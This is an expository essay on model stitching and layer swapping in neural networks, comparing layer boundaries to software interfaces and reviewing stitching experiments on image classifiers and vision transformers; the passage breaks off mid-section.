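# Model stitching and layer swapping as tests for interfaces between network layers

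## What it would mean for a layer boundary to be an interface

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one trained neural network to the upper layers of another, usually with a small trained map between them. "Layer swapping" is a looser term for moving whole layers within one network or between two. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to compare image classifiers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, extended it to networks that differed in training data, training method and width.

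Stitched and rearranged networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, which is odd because nobody designed their layers to be separated. Software engineers deliberately build programs from separable parts that connect through interfaces. Perhaps training produces something like interfaces between layers. Whether it does depends on what a layer boundary is and what would count as an interface there.

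### Layers, activations and residual connections

A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage is a layer (or block). In the notation of *KLAS* (2026), a method that uses stitching to trade accuracy against computing cost, a network with m layers is a composition:

f = f_m ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1

Here f_1 acts on the input, f_2 acts on the result, and so on up to f_m, whose result is the network's output. Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next for a given input, and a layer boundary is the point where they pass. In a language model, the activations at a boundary are one long vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). "Lower" layers are nearer the input, and "upper" layers are nearer the output.

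In a plain network, each layer replaces its input x with an output y = f(x), where f is the computation the layer has learned. Many modern networks, including nearly all language models, have residual connections instead. These carry the input past the layer, which adds an update to it, so that y = x + f(x). Suppose one of the numbers in x is 10 and f returns 0.5 for it. The plain layer passes on 0.5, and the residual layer passes on 10.5. If f returns 0, the residual layer still passes on 10, but the plain layer passes on 0 and the signal is lost.

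Three residual layers in a row, starting from x_0, produce

x_3 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + f_3(x_2).

The output is a running sum to which every layer contributes. The layers still depend on one another, since f_3 acts on a sum that already contains the updates of f_1 and f_2. But x and f(x) must have the same shape to be added, so a run of residual layers has the same number of activations at every boundary. An experimenter can therefore remove or move a layer without a mismatch of dimensions, although image networks do change shape at a few points. The deletion experiments address how much of the tolerance to deletion comes from this arithmetic alone.

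A transformer, the design behind current language models, has two parts in each layer: an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each part has its own residual connection. "Layer" here means the two parts together, and the boundary comes after both. Most experimenters also cut there. Bansal and colleagues stitched only between the blocks of their image networks, though they note that one could cut inside a block. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on the output of whole blocks because it captures the combined effect of the attention and feed-forward parts. Cutting between blocks also avoids a problem inside them, where the signal runs along two paths, the update and the input that bypasses it. A cut through only one of these paths does not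 separate the network into a lower and an upper part.

### Interfaces and contracts in software

An interface is a boundary at which an engineer can replace one part without changing the other, provided an agreed condition, called the contract, holds. Suppose a program has two routines. One reads a file of names and returns them as a list. The other looks up a name by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. This lookup works only if the list is in alphabetical order, so the contract is that the list is in that order and contains exactly the names in the file. A programmer can replace the first routine with a faster one that sorts by a different method, and the lookup will still work.

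Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, drew on earlier research into proving programs correct and described a routine's contract by two conditions. The precondition must hold when the routine starts, and the routine must ensure the postcondition when it ends. Writing them down shows where a fault lies, because a violated precondition is a bug in the caller and a violated postcondition is a bug in the routine. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a caller who meets the stated conditions has no other obligations. He also distinguishes demanding routines, which have strong preconditions and leave most of the work to the caller, from tolerant ones, which accept almost any input.

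David Parnas argued in 1971 that the connections between program modules are the assumptions they make about each other, not just the data they pass (summarised by Adrian Colyer in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, 2016). An assumption here is any condition a module needs in order to work correctly, whether or not anybody had it in mind. The practical test is to replace a module. In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss describe their redesign of the flight software for the A-7E aircraft. One aim of the redesign was that any combination of old and new module versions should run, as long as the interfaces stayed the same.

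### The assume-guarantee rule

Engineers use contracts to split up a formal proof that a system works. Suppose the lower part of a system passes its output to the upper part, and let G and A be two sets of possible values at the boundary.

1. Every output of the lower part lies in G (its guarantee).
2. The upper part works on every input in A (its assumption).
3. G lies inside A.

The whole system therefore works. In the program above, A is the set of alphabetical lists. If the lower routine also removes duplicates, G is the smaller set of alphabetical lists without duplicates, and the rule still applies. Nobody has to examine the two routines together, and anyone who replaces the lower routine only has to prove that the new routine's outputs lie in A.

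*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest form of the rule for systems in which a neural network runs beside ordinary software. One shows that one component has the desired property under an assumption, then that the other component makes the assumption true. The logic is trivial, and the main challenge, according to the paper, is finding assumptions and guarantees that suit the rule.

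A lower routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy "in alphabetical order", but every lookup would fail, so the contract also has to mention the names in the file. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that contracts are insufficient if the interface does not preserve the meaning they depend on. Strictly, then, G and A should contain pairs of an original input and a value at the boundary, so that "works" can mean "gives the right answer for that input".

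A guarantee usually also depends on a condition. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) writes contracts in the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ C ⟨⟨G⟩⟩, meaning that component C must satisfy guarantee G when assumption A about its surroundings holds. The lower part of the name program would assume that the file is readable.

### Carrying the rule over to a layer boundary

If we cut a trained network at a boundary, G is now the set of activations that the lower layers produce, and A is the set of activations on which the upper layers still perform to a stated tolerance. G depends on which inputs we consider, since photographs and X-rays produce different activations, and A depends on the tolerance we choose. For example, *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) counts two vision models as stitchable if the joined model has "limited performance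 degradation" compared with the intact one. Closeness to the usual activations is a poor substitute for this performance criterion. In the same paper, a stitch that brought the activations at the cut close to the expected ones still left a relatively large distance at the final layer.

Neither set is written down. The program code fixes only the shape of the activations, so the upper layers will compute an answer from any numbers of the right shape, with no error message if the answer is nonsense. Training doesn't specify the sets either. Bansal and colleagues write that networks train end to end with "no explicit constraints on their intermediate representations". Training adjusts both parts together until the pair does well on the training data, so G probably lies mostly inside A for data of that sort. It leaves open how far A extends beyond G, which is what matters for replacement. If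 A is much larger than G, many lower parts will work with the upper layers. If A is hardly larger, the upper layers are a demanding routine in Meyer's sense, and hardly any lower part will work except the one they trained with.

Experience with software gives some reason to expect a small A. *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, from the maintainers of Abseil, Google's C++ library, describes how other code came to depend on the existing behaviour of GoodFastHash, a hash function (a routine that turns data into short numerical keys), even though a comment in the code said the algorithm might change. Some tests relied on a stable order of items, and some production systems relied on the keys never changing. Improvements to the function stalled. Parnas had expected this kind of dependence because good programmers use whatever information is available, and his remedy was to hide information about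 the inside of a module. Ordinary training hides nothing from the upper layers, which receive every activation at the boundary, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can exploit any regularity in those activations that lowers the loss. This is only an argument from analogy, so the actual size of A remains an empirical question.

We know in advance that directly swapping layers can fail even between networks that compute the same function. Suppose two activations at a boundary, a and b, measure the evidence for "dog" and for "cat", and the upper layers compute a − b. A second network might hold the same two quantities in the opposite order and subtract the first from the second. The two networks give identical answers to every input, but plugging the lower layers of the second into the upper layers of the first gives b − a, which swaps the "dog" and "cat" answers. Bansal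 and colleagues make this point about networks that are identical up to a permutation of their neurons, and this is why stitching normally allows a small trained map at the cut. The A-7E designers faced a similar problem in software. They knew that replacement sensors would measure the same angle but deliver it in a different format, so they set aside a module to hide the difference. A boundary can still be an interface if it needs such an adapter, as long as the adapter only translates between formats and does none of the layers' computation.

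Stitching and deletion experiments also measure something weaker than the rule requires, because they report an average over a test set and the rule covers every input. If a modified classifier's error rate is one percentage point higher than the original's, the classifier may be slightly less certain about many borderline images, or it may fail completely on one rare kind of image. The second case would violate a contract that requires adequate performance on every input.

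### Two questions that need separate answers

Stitching tests whether two networks have compatible contracts at the same boundary. G(P) is the set of activations that network P produces at the boundary, and A(Q) is the set on which the upper layers of network Q perform adequately. The lower part of P can replace that of Q if G(P), after any permitted translation, lies inside A(Q). The reverse exchange is a separate test, because it requires G(Q) to lie inside A(P). For example, Bansal and colleagues found that lower layers from a wider network improved a thinner one, but not vice versa.

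Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme answers. In the "snowflakes" scenario, separately trained networks learn completely incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same ones.

Deleting or reordering layers tests whether different boundaries of one network share a contract. Layer k lies between boundary k − 1 and boundary k. Deleting it sends the activations of boundary k − 1 straight to the layers above boundary k, which does no harm if G at boundary k − 1 lies inside A at boundary k. For an exchange of layers k and k + 1 to do no harm, the activations produced by running both in the swapped order must lie inside A at boundary k + 1.

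A network can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Two plain networks might both represent edges at boundary 1, shapes at boundary 2 and objects at boundary 3. Stitching them together would then succeed at every boundary, but deleting the second layer from either network would give the third layer edges when it needs shapes. Two residual networks might instead do most of their computation in the first layer and make small corrections in the later ones, so that each still works after losing a later layer. But if one network names colours and its first layer discards outlines, while the other classifies shapes and its upper layers need outlines, no stitching map can restore the missing information. Good results from deletion are therefore no evidence that two networks are compatible, and a successful stitch does not show that the layers within either network are interchangeable.

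### Three meanings of "layer swapping"

The term "swapping" obscures this distinction because researchers use it in two senses. Some use it for reordering the layers within one model, which belongs with the question about different boundaries of a single network. Others use it for replacing layers of one model with layers from another. Bansal and colleagues use the second sense when they describe "swapping out" the lower layers of a network, with a trained map at the join. Layers can also be exchanged between models without a map.

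A third usage refers to replacing activations while leaving the layers in place. Chauhan and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, Gemma and DeepSeek to answer small logic puzzles with "true", "false" or "unknown". In their "layer swap", they replaced all the activations of one layer with those of another and measured the change in the correct answer's score. Layers were less interchangeable on puzzles with "if … then" rules than on puzzles with "all … are" rules. When both sets of activations come from the same prompt, this is equivalent to skipping or repeating layers: if the output of layer 3 replaces that of layer 5, layer 6 runs on layer 3's output, as if layers 4 and 5 were missing. The equivalence doesn't hold for their interchange interventions, which insert activations from a different prompt. Those show where in the network a piece of information has its effect, but provide little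 evidence about whether one trained part can replace another. From here on, "layer swapping" means reordering layers or exchanging them between models, not replacing activations.

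## Joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another

A stitched network connects the lower layers of one network, the sender, to the upper layers of another, the receiver, through a small map. If the stitched network performs nearly as well as the intact receiver, most of the sender's activations lie in the receiver's set A after the map is applied. How much this reveals about the two networks depends on how much of the computation the map performs.

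### How a map repairs the join

The dog-and-cat networks failed to join because they had the same two activations in opposite orders. An example shows how a map fixes this. Let Q be a network that takes one number x and has two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its upper part, the readout, computes h₁ − h₂. For x = 3 the activations are (3, 0) and the output is 3. For x = −2 they are (0, 2) and the output is −2, so Q returns its input.

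Let P be a copy of Q with its two neurons swapped. For x = 3, P's activations are (0, 3). P's readout is swapped to match, so P also returns 3, but Q's readout applied to P's activations gives 0 − 3 = −3. Inserting the permutation matrix M with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) at the join corrects this. Since (0, 3)M = (3, 0), Q's readout then returns 3.

P could differ from Q in other ways that leave its output unchanged. Suppose it also doubles one neuron's activation and halves the weight that multiplies it. A permutation is then no longer enough to join the networks, because the map must also rescale that neuron. Training starts from random weights, so nothing fixes the order or scale of the neurons in advance.

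### Building and scoring a stitched network

The experimenter picks a boundary ℓ, usually the same one in both networks, and freezes both halves, so that their trained weights stay unchanged. Only the stitching layer s between them learns. The stitched network is

F = Q_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ P_{≤ℓ}

where P_{≤ℓ} is the sender up to the boundary and Q_{>ℓ} is the receiver above it. The experimenter fits s on training data and then measures F on held-out test data. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

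penalty = min_{s ∈ S} L(Q_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ P_{≤ℓ}) − L(Q)

Here S is the family of maps that the experimenter permits, and L is the loss or error rate. If the intact receiver misclassifies 8% of the test images and the best stitched network misclassifies 10%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that the sender's lower layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own. (The paper has "non-negative" at this point, which must be a slip, because its formula subtracts losses.)

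Researchers fit the map by gradient descent, which may not find the best map in S. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, therefore treat a stitched network's performance as a lower bound on what the best map could achieve. A high penalty can mean either that the networks are incompatible or that gradient descent found a poor map.

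The choice of S amounts to a decision about which differences between two networks count as mere format. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, set out the usual classes of transformation, and the stitching families correspond closely to them:

| Family | What the map can do to d activations | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder them | None, only a choice of order |
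| Orthogonal | Rotate and reflect them, keeping all distances and angles | d(d − 1)/2 |
| Affine | Mix, stretch and shift them, or drop some | d² + d |
| 1×1 convolution | Apply one affine map to the d channels at every image position | d² + d |
| Linear map per token | Apply one linear map to the d activations of every token | d² |

The last two families need far fewer parameters than an unrestricted affine map. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. A boundary with 16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 16,384 activations, so an unrestricted affine map would need about 268 million weights. A 1×1 convolution needs only 272 parameters because it reuses the same map at every position, but it cannot move information from one part of the image to another. Bansal and colleagues tried wider filters, up to 9×9, and the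 test error hardly changed. They preferred the 1×1 version because folding it into the neighbouring layer gives the stitched network the same architecture as the originals. For their transformers, they applied a 768 × 768 matrix to each token separately.

*Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) builds ensembles by stitching separately trained networks together, and still uses only 1×1 convolutions and linear layers to connect them.

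### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

Task-loss matching trains s to make the stitched network do well on the task. An image passes through the sender, then s, then the receiver's upper layers. The loss compares the output with the correct label, and gradients flow back through the frozen upper layers to adjust only s. Csiszárik and colleagues mostly used the receiver's own output probabilities instead of the labels as the target. They tried both and found that the results were very highly correlated.

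Direct matching doesn't use the upper layers at all during fitting. The experimenter runs the same n inputs through both networks and records the activations at the boundary as the rows of two matrices, X_P for the sender and X_Q for the receiver. The stitching matrix is the M that minimises

‖X_P M − X_Q‖²

the sum of squared differences between the translated activations and the ones the receiver normally gets. The solution is M = X_P⁺ X_Q, where X_P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X_P, and an extra column of ones in X_P supplies the shift. In the two-neuron example, the inputs 3 and −2 give X_P the rows (0, 3) and (2, 0), and give X_Q the rows (3, 0) and (0, 2). Least squares then recovers the permutation exactly. If the experimenter permits only orthogonal maps there is again a closed formula: decompose X_PᵀX_Q into its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ and take M = UVᵀ.

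The fit between real networks always leaves some error, and even a small error can make the answer wrong. Suppose the translated h₁ in the example is 0.1 too high. This hardly matters when the correct value of h₁ − h₂ is 3, but when it is −0.05 the answer changes sign. Least squares penalises both errors equally, whereas task-loss matching penalises each according to its effect on the answer.

A drawback of task-loss matching is that it can succeed with activations unlike those the receiver normally gets. Csiszárik and colleagues started task-loss training from the least-squares solution and tracked both the task loss and how closely the activations matched. As the task loss fell, the match worsened. The match could hardly have improved, since least squares had already found the closest one, but the best map for the task was some distance from the best map for the activations.

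They also forced the map through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, where task-loss matching clearly did better than least-squares matching. Least-squares matching keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, which are apparently not always the ones the upper layers use.

### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They took lower layers from three other networks of similar design, one trained on ImageNet, one on the Places collection of scenes, and one on a mixture of the two. For each cut, they fitted a bank of linear filters by task-loss matching on ImageNet training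 images.

Without a fitted map, the joined networks misclassified more than 99% of the images. With one, the error rates on ImageNet validation images were as follows, against 43% for the intact AlexNet:

| Cut after | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
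| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

When the networks were joined after the first layer, the source of the lower layers made no measurable difference. When they were joined after the fifth, using the Places network's lower layers worsened performance by 22 percentage points. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers compute generic image codes and later layers are more specific to their task. The results fit that view, but they don't show why performance fell at layer 5, because two explanations predict the same drop. The Places network may have discarded details of objects that a scene classifier doesn't need, or it may have kept them in a form that linear filters cannot recover.

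A related experiment in the same paper gave early evidence that matching activations more closely does not always preserve a network's accuracy better. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted linear maps inside AlexNet to compensate for turning the input image upside down. From the third layer on, maps fitted to reproduce the activations had lower reconstruction error, but maps fitted on the task loss led to far fewer classification errors.

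### How far an affine map goes

Two groups independently returned to stitching in 2021. Csiszárik and colleagues concentrated on the map between the networks. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights, then joined them at each boundary with a single affine 1×1 convolution. ResNet-20, which has residual connections, and Tiny-10, a plain stack of convolutions, classified small images from CIFAR-10 into ten categories. Inception V1 predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces from the CelebA collection.

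Task-loss matching preserved almost all of the accuracy in ResNet-20 and also worked throughout Tiny-10. Its worst result came from cutting ResNet-20 after the first convolution, where the stitched network still had 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many boundaries, including nearly all of those in Tiny-10, but performance collapsed at several others. The most reliable method was to start from the least-squares solution used in direct matching and then train with the task loss. Training from random starting values sometimes got stuck at a poor map, so a single failed run is weak evidence that no good map exists.

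The face experiments produced the highest percentages. Stitches between two CelebA networks kept at least 99.8% of the receiver's accuracy. When the sender had trained on ImageNet, the figure was still 97% at the highest boundary. But most face attributes are rare or very common, so a program that always gave the more frequent answer would reach about 88% of the receiver's accuracy. The 97% stitch therefore kept roughly three quarters of the receiver's improvement over that baseline.

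The two-neuron example is idealised, because a stitching matrix usually has to combine several of the sender's neurons to produce each of the receiver's. If training only shuffled neurons, each row of the matrix would need only one nonzero entry. Csiszárik and colleagues pushed more of the entries in Tiny-10's stitching matrices towards zero, and the accuracy of direct matching dropped drastically when around 80–90% of them were zero. Task-loss matching lost less accuracy at that level, but its accuracy also fell as the matrices became sparser.

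### Different seeds, methods and amounts of training

Bansal and colleagues kept the map fixed and varied the networks. In the simplest case, the two networks had the same architecture and task but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Across several architectures trained on CIFAR-10-like images, stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error. The result was similar for networks trained on disjoint sets of images.

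Myrtle CNN, one of the architectures, has four convolutional layers, each with normalisation, a nonlinearity and pooling (a step that shrinks the grid), followed by a fully connected output layer. This description includes no residual connections, and Tiny-10 has none either. Stitching between seeds therefore works in networks where each layer replaces its input, so it does not require the running sum that residual networks carry from layer to layer.

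The group then compared training methods. Supervised training uses labelled images to train every layer. The self-supervised methods SimCLR, SwAV and DINO learn from unlabelled images, and here only a final linear classifier was trained with labels. Replacing the lower layers of a supervised ResNet-50 with those of a self-supervised one raised the error on ImageNet by up to about 5 percentage points. This is more surprising than the result for seeds, because the self-supervised lower layers were not trained to separate the ImageNet categories.

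Bansal and colleagues also trained some senders only to tell animals from objects, and others with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels randomised. Except in the fully random case, the first half of the sender's layers worked about as well for an ordinary ten-category receiver as the receiver's own. Penalties appeared in the later half.

In another set of experiments, the sender was better than the receiver. Lower layers from a network trained on 25,000 images reduced the error of a receiver trained on 10,000, so the penalty was negative. Lower layers from epoch 160 of training also improved the same network at epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). These improvements were not guaranteed, because a network trained on more data might have learned a different kind of feature that the weaker upper layers could not use.

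Extra data helped mainly the middle layers. Bansal and colleagues therefore froze some early and late layers of a ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 images and trained the rest on all 50,000. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the ordinary network's according to the main text, or about 3 according to the appendix.

### The untrained sender as a control

A sufficiently flexible stitching layer could learn the missing computation itself, in which case a low penalty would not be evidence about the sender. Bansal and colleagues tested for this by stitching in the lower layers of an untrained network with random weights. The penalty was high at late boundaries, so an affine map cannot make up for many untrained layers. At early boundaries, however, the penalty was low.

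A successful stitch near the input is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, since untrained lower layers also pass. Bansal and colleagues infer that early layers resemble random ones. Another possibility is that one or two random layers preserve most of the information in the image, and the many trained layers above the cut can do the remaining processing. Under either explanation, the informative results come from the middle and late boundaries. Both explanations also show why experimenters don't retrain everything above the cut. When Bansal and colleagues did this with a ResNet-164, the retrained network could do well even on top of untrained layers. Later researchers found that even noise can pass the stitching test under some conditions, which is a more serious problem than the results at early layers.

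### Stitching connectivity and modularity

The results for different seeds led Bansal and colleagues to define when two networks are stitching-connected. They start with two networks of the same m-layer architecture and replace the first layer of one with the first layer of the other, then the first two layers, and so on, fitting a stitching layer each time. This produces networks S₀, S₁, …, S_m, beginning with one original and ending with the other. The two originals are stitching-connected if every network in the sequence has a test loss comparable to theirs. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that, for natural architectures and data, almost any two networks from the same training procedure are stitching-connected. For most tasks, a very large number of weight settings fit the training data. If the conjecture is true, gradient descent reaches only a narrow selection of them, whose internal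 representations are nearly equivalent.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that neural networks have "a certain kind of *modularity*", meaning that one can plug in better layers without retraining the whole network. Their measurements support this on average across test images, for networks of similar design and at every boundary they tried. In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, the translated G(P) lies mostly inside A(Q) for a fair range of senders P trained separately from Q.

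The comparison with software is weaker for the adapter. A programmer can replace a module knowing only its contract, but these experimenters fitted a new stitching layer for each pair of networks and each cut. They trained it on labelled images, using gradients that passed through the upper layers it was connecting to. Ten networks would need up to 90 adapters at a single boundary, one for each ordered pair. If the networks shared a common format, 20 would be enough, with one into the format and one out of it for each network. Low penalties between pairs are compatible with a common format, but the experimenters did not test for one.

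### Stitching compared with CKA

The standard alternative is centered kernel alignment (CKA), an index from 0 to 1 of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to each other. A recent survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), counts it among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

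where X and Y hold the two networks' activations with the mean of each column subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged. It needs no training, so it is much cheaper than stitching.

Stitching is asymmetric, so it can show which of two sets of activations is better, whereas CKA is symmetric and can show only that they differ. Bansal and colleagues used this asymmetry to show that more data or width improved the lower layers. The stitching penalty is also easier to interpret because it is in the units of the task, such as three extra errors per hundred images, while the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 is hard to explain.

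CKA also depends on activations that nothing uses. Suppose a boundary has 64 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, and we add 1,000 activations of independent noise with the same variance. CKA between the old and new versions is √(64/1064), or about 0.25, even though the useful information is unchanged. A stitching layer can give the noise zero weight, so the penalty is zero.

CKA and stitching also give different results on actual networks. Bansal and colleagues compared a SimCLR network with a supervised one on CIFAR-10 and measured CKA between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points. Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately produced such a difference by stitching a ResNet to itself. They started from the identity map and trained it to lower CKA while keeping the task loss low. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy stayed essentially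 the same.

This self-stitch is also direct evidence about the size of A. The upper layers kept their accuracy on activations arranged quite differently from the usual ones, so A extends well beyond G in at least some directions. However, training selected for harmless directions, so a random change of the same size might do far more damage.

Whether stitching is the better measure depends on the purpose. Bansal and colleagues called it "a much better suited tool" for studying representations in their preprint, but wrote in the published version only that it can be better suited in various scenarios. The softer wording seems right, since a stitching penalty is always specific to one task and one family of maps.

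### Larger and less similar vision models

The early experiments mostly joined small networks trained on the same or similar images. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* joins large transformers trained on different data with different objectives, chiefly DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with text. Both have 24 layers. The stitched networks classify satellite images from the fMoW benchmark. The stitching layer is a small two-layer network, which is more flexible than an affine map.

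With DINOv2 as the sender and a cut after layer 2, a stitching layer trained on the task loss from random starting values reached only 25.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a linear classifier on top of the intact SigLIP2. The same kind of stitching layer at the same cut reached 51.7% when it was first trained to reproduce SigLIP2's final-layer activations and then trained on the task. The low accuracy in the first case therefore came from poor fitting, not from incompatibility between the models near the input. The fitting probably failed because the gradient has to pass through 22 frozen layers before it reaches the stitching layer.

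At layer 22 the two-stage method reached 71.8%, far above the intact receiver. Compatibility alone cannot explain so large a gain. The researchers trained the stitching layer on satellite images but left the models on either side with their general-purpose weights, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary learning of the new task. To separate the two effects, they inserted the same stitching layer into each intact model at the same cuts and trained it in the same way. These self-stitched models are a fairer baseline than the intact receiver. Stitches between different models consistently outperformed them in both directions, which suggests that each sender supplied useful information that the receiver's own lower layers did not.

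## Why a working stitch need not show a shared interface

Several groups have stitched networks together at badly mismatched layers, such as layer 7 into layer 2, and many of these stitches work. Most of the early experiments joined corresponding layers, such as layer 3 to layer 3, and researchers took a low penalty as a sign that the two sets of activations serve the same function. Under that interpretation, the mismatched stitches should have failed.

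### Late layers stitched into early ones

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, one for every design with one or two residual blocks in each of four stages. All had accuracy above 90%. For every ordered pair of networks, they stitched every block of the sender into every block of the receiver by task-loss matching. When the grids at the two boundaries differed in size, the stitching layer also resized the grid.

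Stitching succeeded, with accuracy near 90%, whenever the cut in the sender was at least as deep, as a fraction of the network's length, as the cut in the receiver. The researchers had expected each sender layer to fit one receiver layer, or perhaps a few neighbouring ones. In two networks with eight blocks, for example, the output of block 7 could replace the output of block 2. An image then passes through blocks 1 to 7 of the sender and blocks 3 to 8 of the receiver, so it goes through most of the processing twice. Stitching from an early block into a late one did not give high accuracy. Untrained senders did badly except near the input, so the stitching layer was not learning the whole task by itself.

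Hernandez and colleagues saw two main explanations. Networks may discard detail from layer to layer until little but the image's category remains, in which case a stitching layer after a late block only has to pass on the category. Or the stitching layer may produce activations that are quite unlike the usual ones but still lead the receiver to the right answer, which they called the "hacking" hypothesis. Both could be true, since they concern different things: the information the sender supplies and the form in which it reaches the receiver.

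To test for hacking, they compared ordinary stitches with stitches trained to reproduce the receiver's usual activations. The ordinary stitches typically produced activations further from the usual ones, but not by the many orders of magnitude the group had predicted, and they drew no firm conclusion. Average squared distance is also a crude test, because it ignores how much each activation normally varies. Suppose one activation normally varies between −100 and 100 and another between −0.1 and 0.1. Adding 1 to either gives the same squared distance, but the change is unremarkable in the first and gives the second a value that never normally occurs.

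### Stitching a network to itself

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) uses one network as both sender and receiver. If both cuts are at the same boundary, we know the right answer in advance, because a stitching layer that changes nothing reproduces the original network. If the cuts are at different boundaries, the stitched network skips some layers or runs them twice.

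They trained ten copies each of ResNet-18 (8 residual blocks) and ViT-Ti (a small vision transformer with 12 layers) to classify CIFAR-10 images. For each pair of boundaries, they fitted an affine map by direct matching on 100 images, then trained it for 30 more epochs on the task loss. They scored similarity as the stitched network's accuracy divided by the intact network's.

Any sensible measure of similarity should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random seed, it should also pick out the corresponding layer. These are the percentages of cases in which each measure chose correctly, with the rate for random guessing added for comparison:

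| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, different seeds | ViT-Ti, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

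Task-loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. It started from the map found by direct matching, which never makes this error, so training on the task loss must have moved the map away from a good solution.

Direct matching gets perfect scores almost by construction, because a least-squares fit from a set of activations to itself returns the identity map with zero error. The comparison between seeds is a harder test, and there direct matching did well on ResNet-18 but little better than guessing on ViT-Ti when scored by accuracy. The check also counts very small differences as failures, such as when stitching a layer to itself keeps 99.9% of the accuracy and stitching it to a neighbour keeps 100%. The stronger evidence against task-loss matching is that very distant layers could score as high as matching ones.

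### Activations the receiver never normally gets

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss matching produces out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike those the receiver met in training. To find out, they trained a separate detector network for each boundary. The detector first learns to classify images from their normal activations at that boundary. It gives each category c a score z_c, and from these scores it computes an energy:

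E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

A confident classification has low energy. With two categories, for example, scores of 10 and 0 give an energy of about −10, and scores of 1 and 1 give about −1.7. In a second round of training, the detector also receives activations from random images unrelated to CIFAR-10 and learns to give them high energy and normal activations low energy.

They then measured how well energy separates stitched activations from normal ones. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 means energy does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups completely.

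After task-loss matching, most of the stitched networks were still very accurate, but the AUROC was close to 1 for most pairs of layers. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some stitches from a layer to itself produced out-of-distribution activations even though training had started from the identity. With direct matching, high accuracy went together with in-distribution activations.

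Differences in grid size could have caused the effect in ResNet-18, so Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose grids all have the same size. Distant layers still stitched successfully, and the activations were still out of distribution. Together, these results are good evidence for the hacking hypothesis in image classifiers of this size. Balogh and Jelasity did not test other kinds of model, and their experiments already took more than a year and a half of computing time on a single graphics processor.

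The detectors had to be complete networks. Smaller detectors, with the same design as the receiver's upper layers, classified the activations well but were very poor at recognising out-of-distribution ones at deep boundaries. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the smaller detectors lacked capacity. If so, a network's upper layers may be too small to detect out-of-distribution input, even with training.

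### Stitching without shared information

Out-of-distribution activations could still carry the same information as the usual ones in an unusual form. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, therefore built networks knowing what information each one carried. They added coloured backgrounds to the handwritten digits of MNIST, then trained one ResNet-18 to identify the colour and ignore the digit, and another to identify the digit and ignore the colour. They fitted the stitching layer by task-loss matching on images in which each digit had its own background colour, so either the digit or the colour was enough to classify the image.

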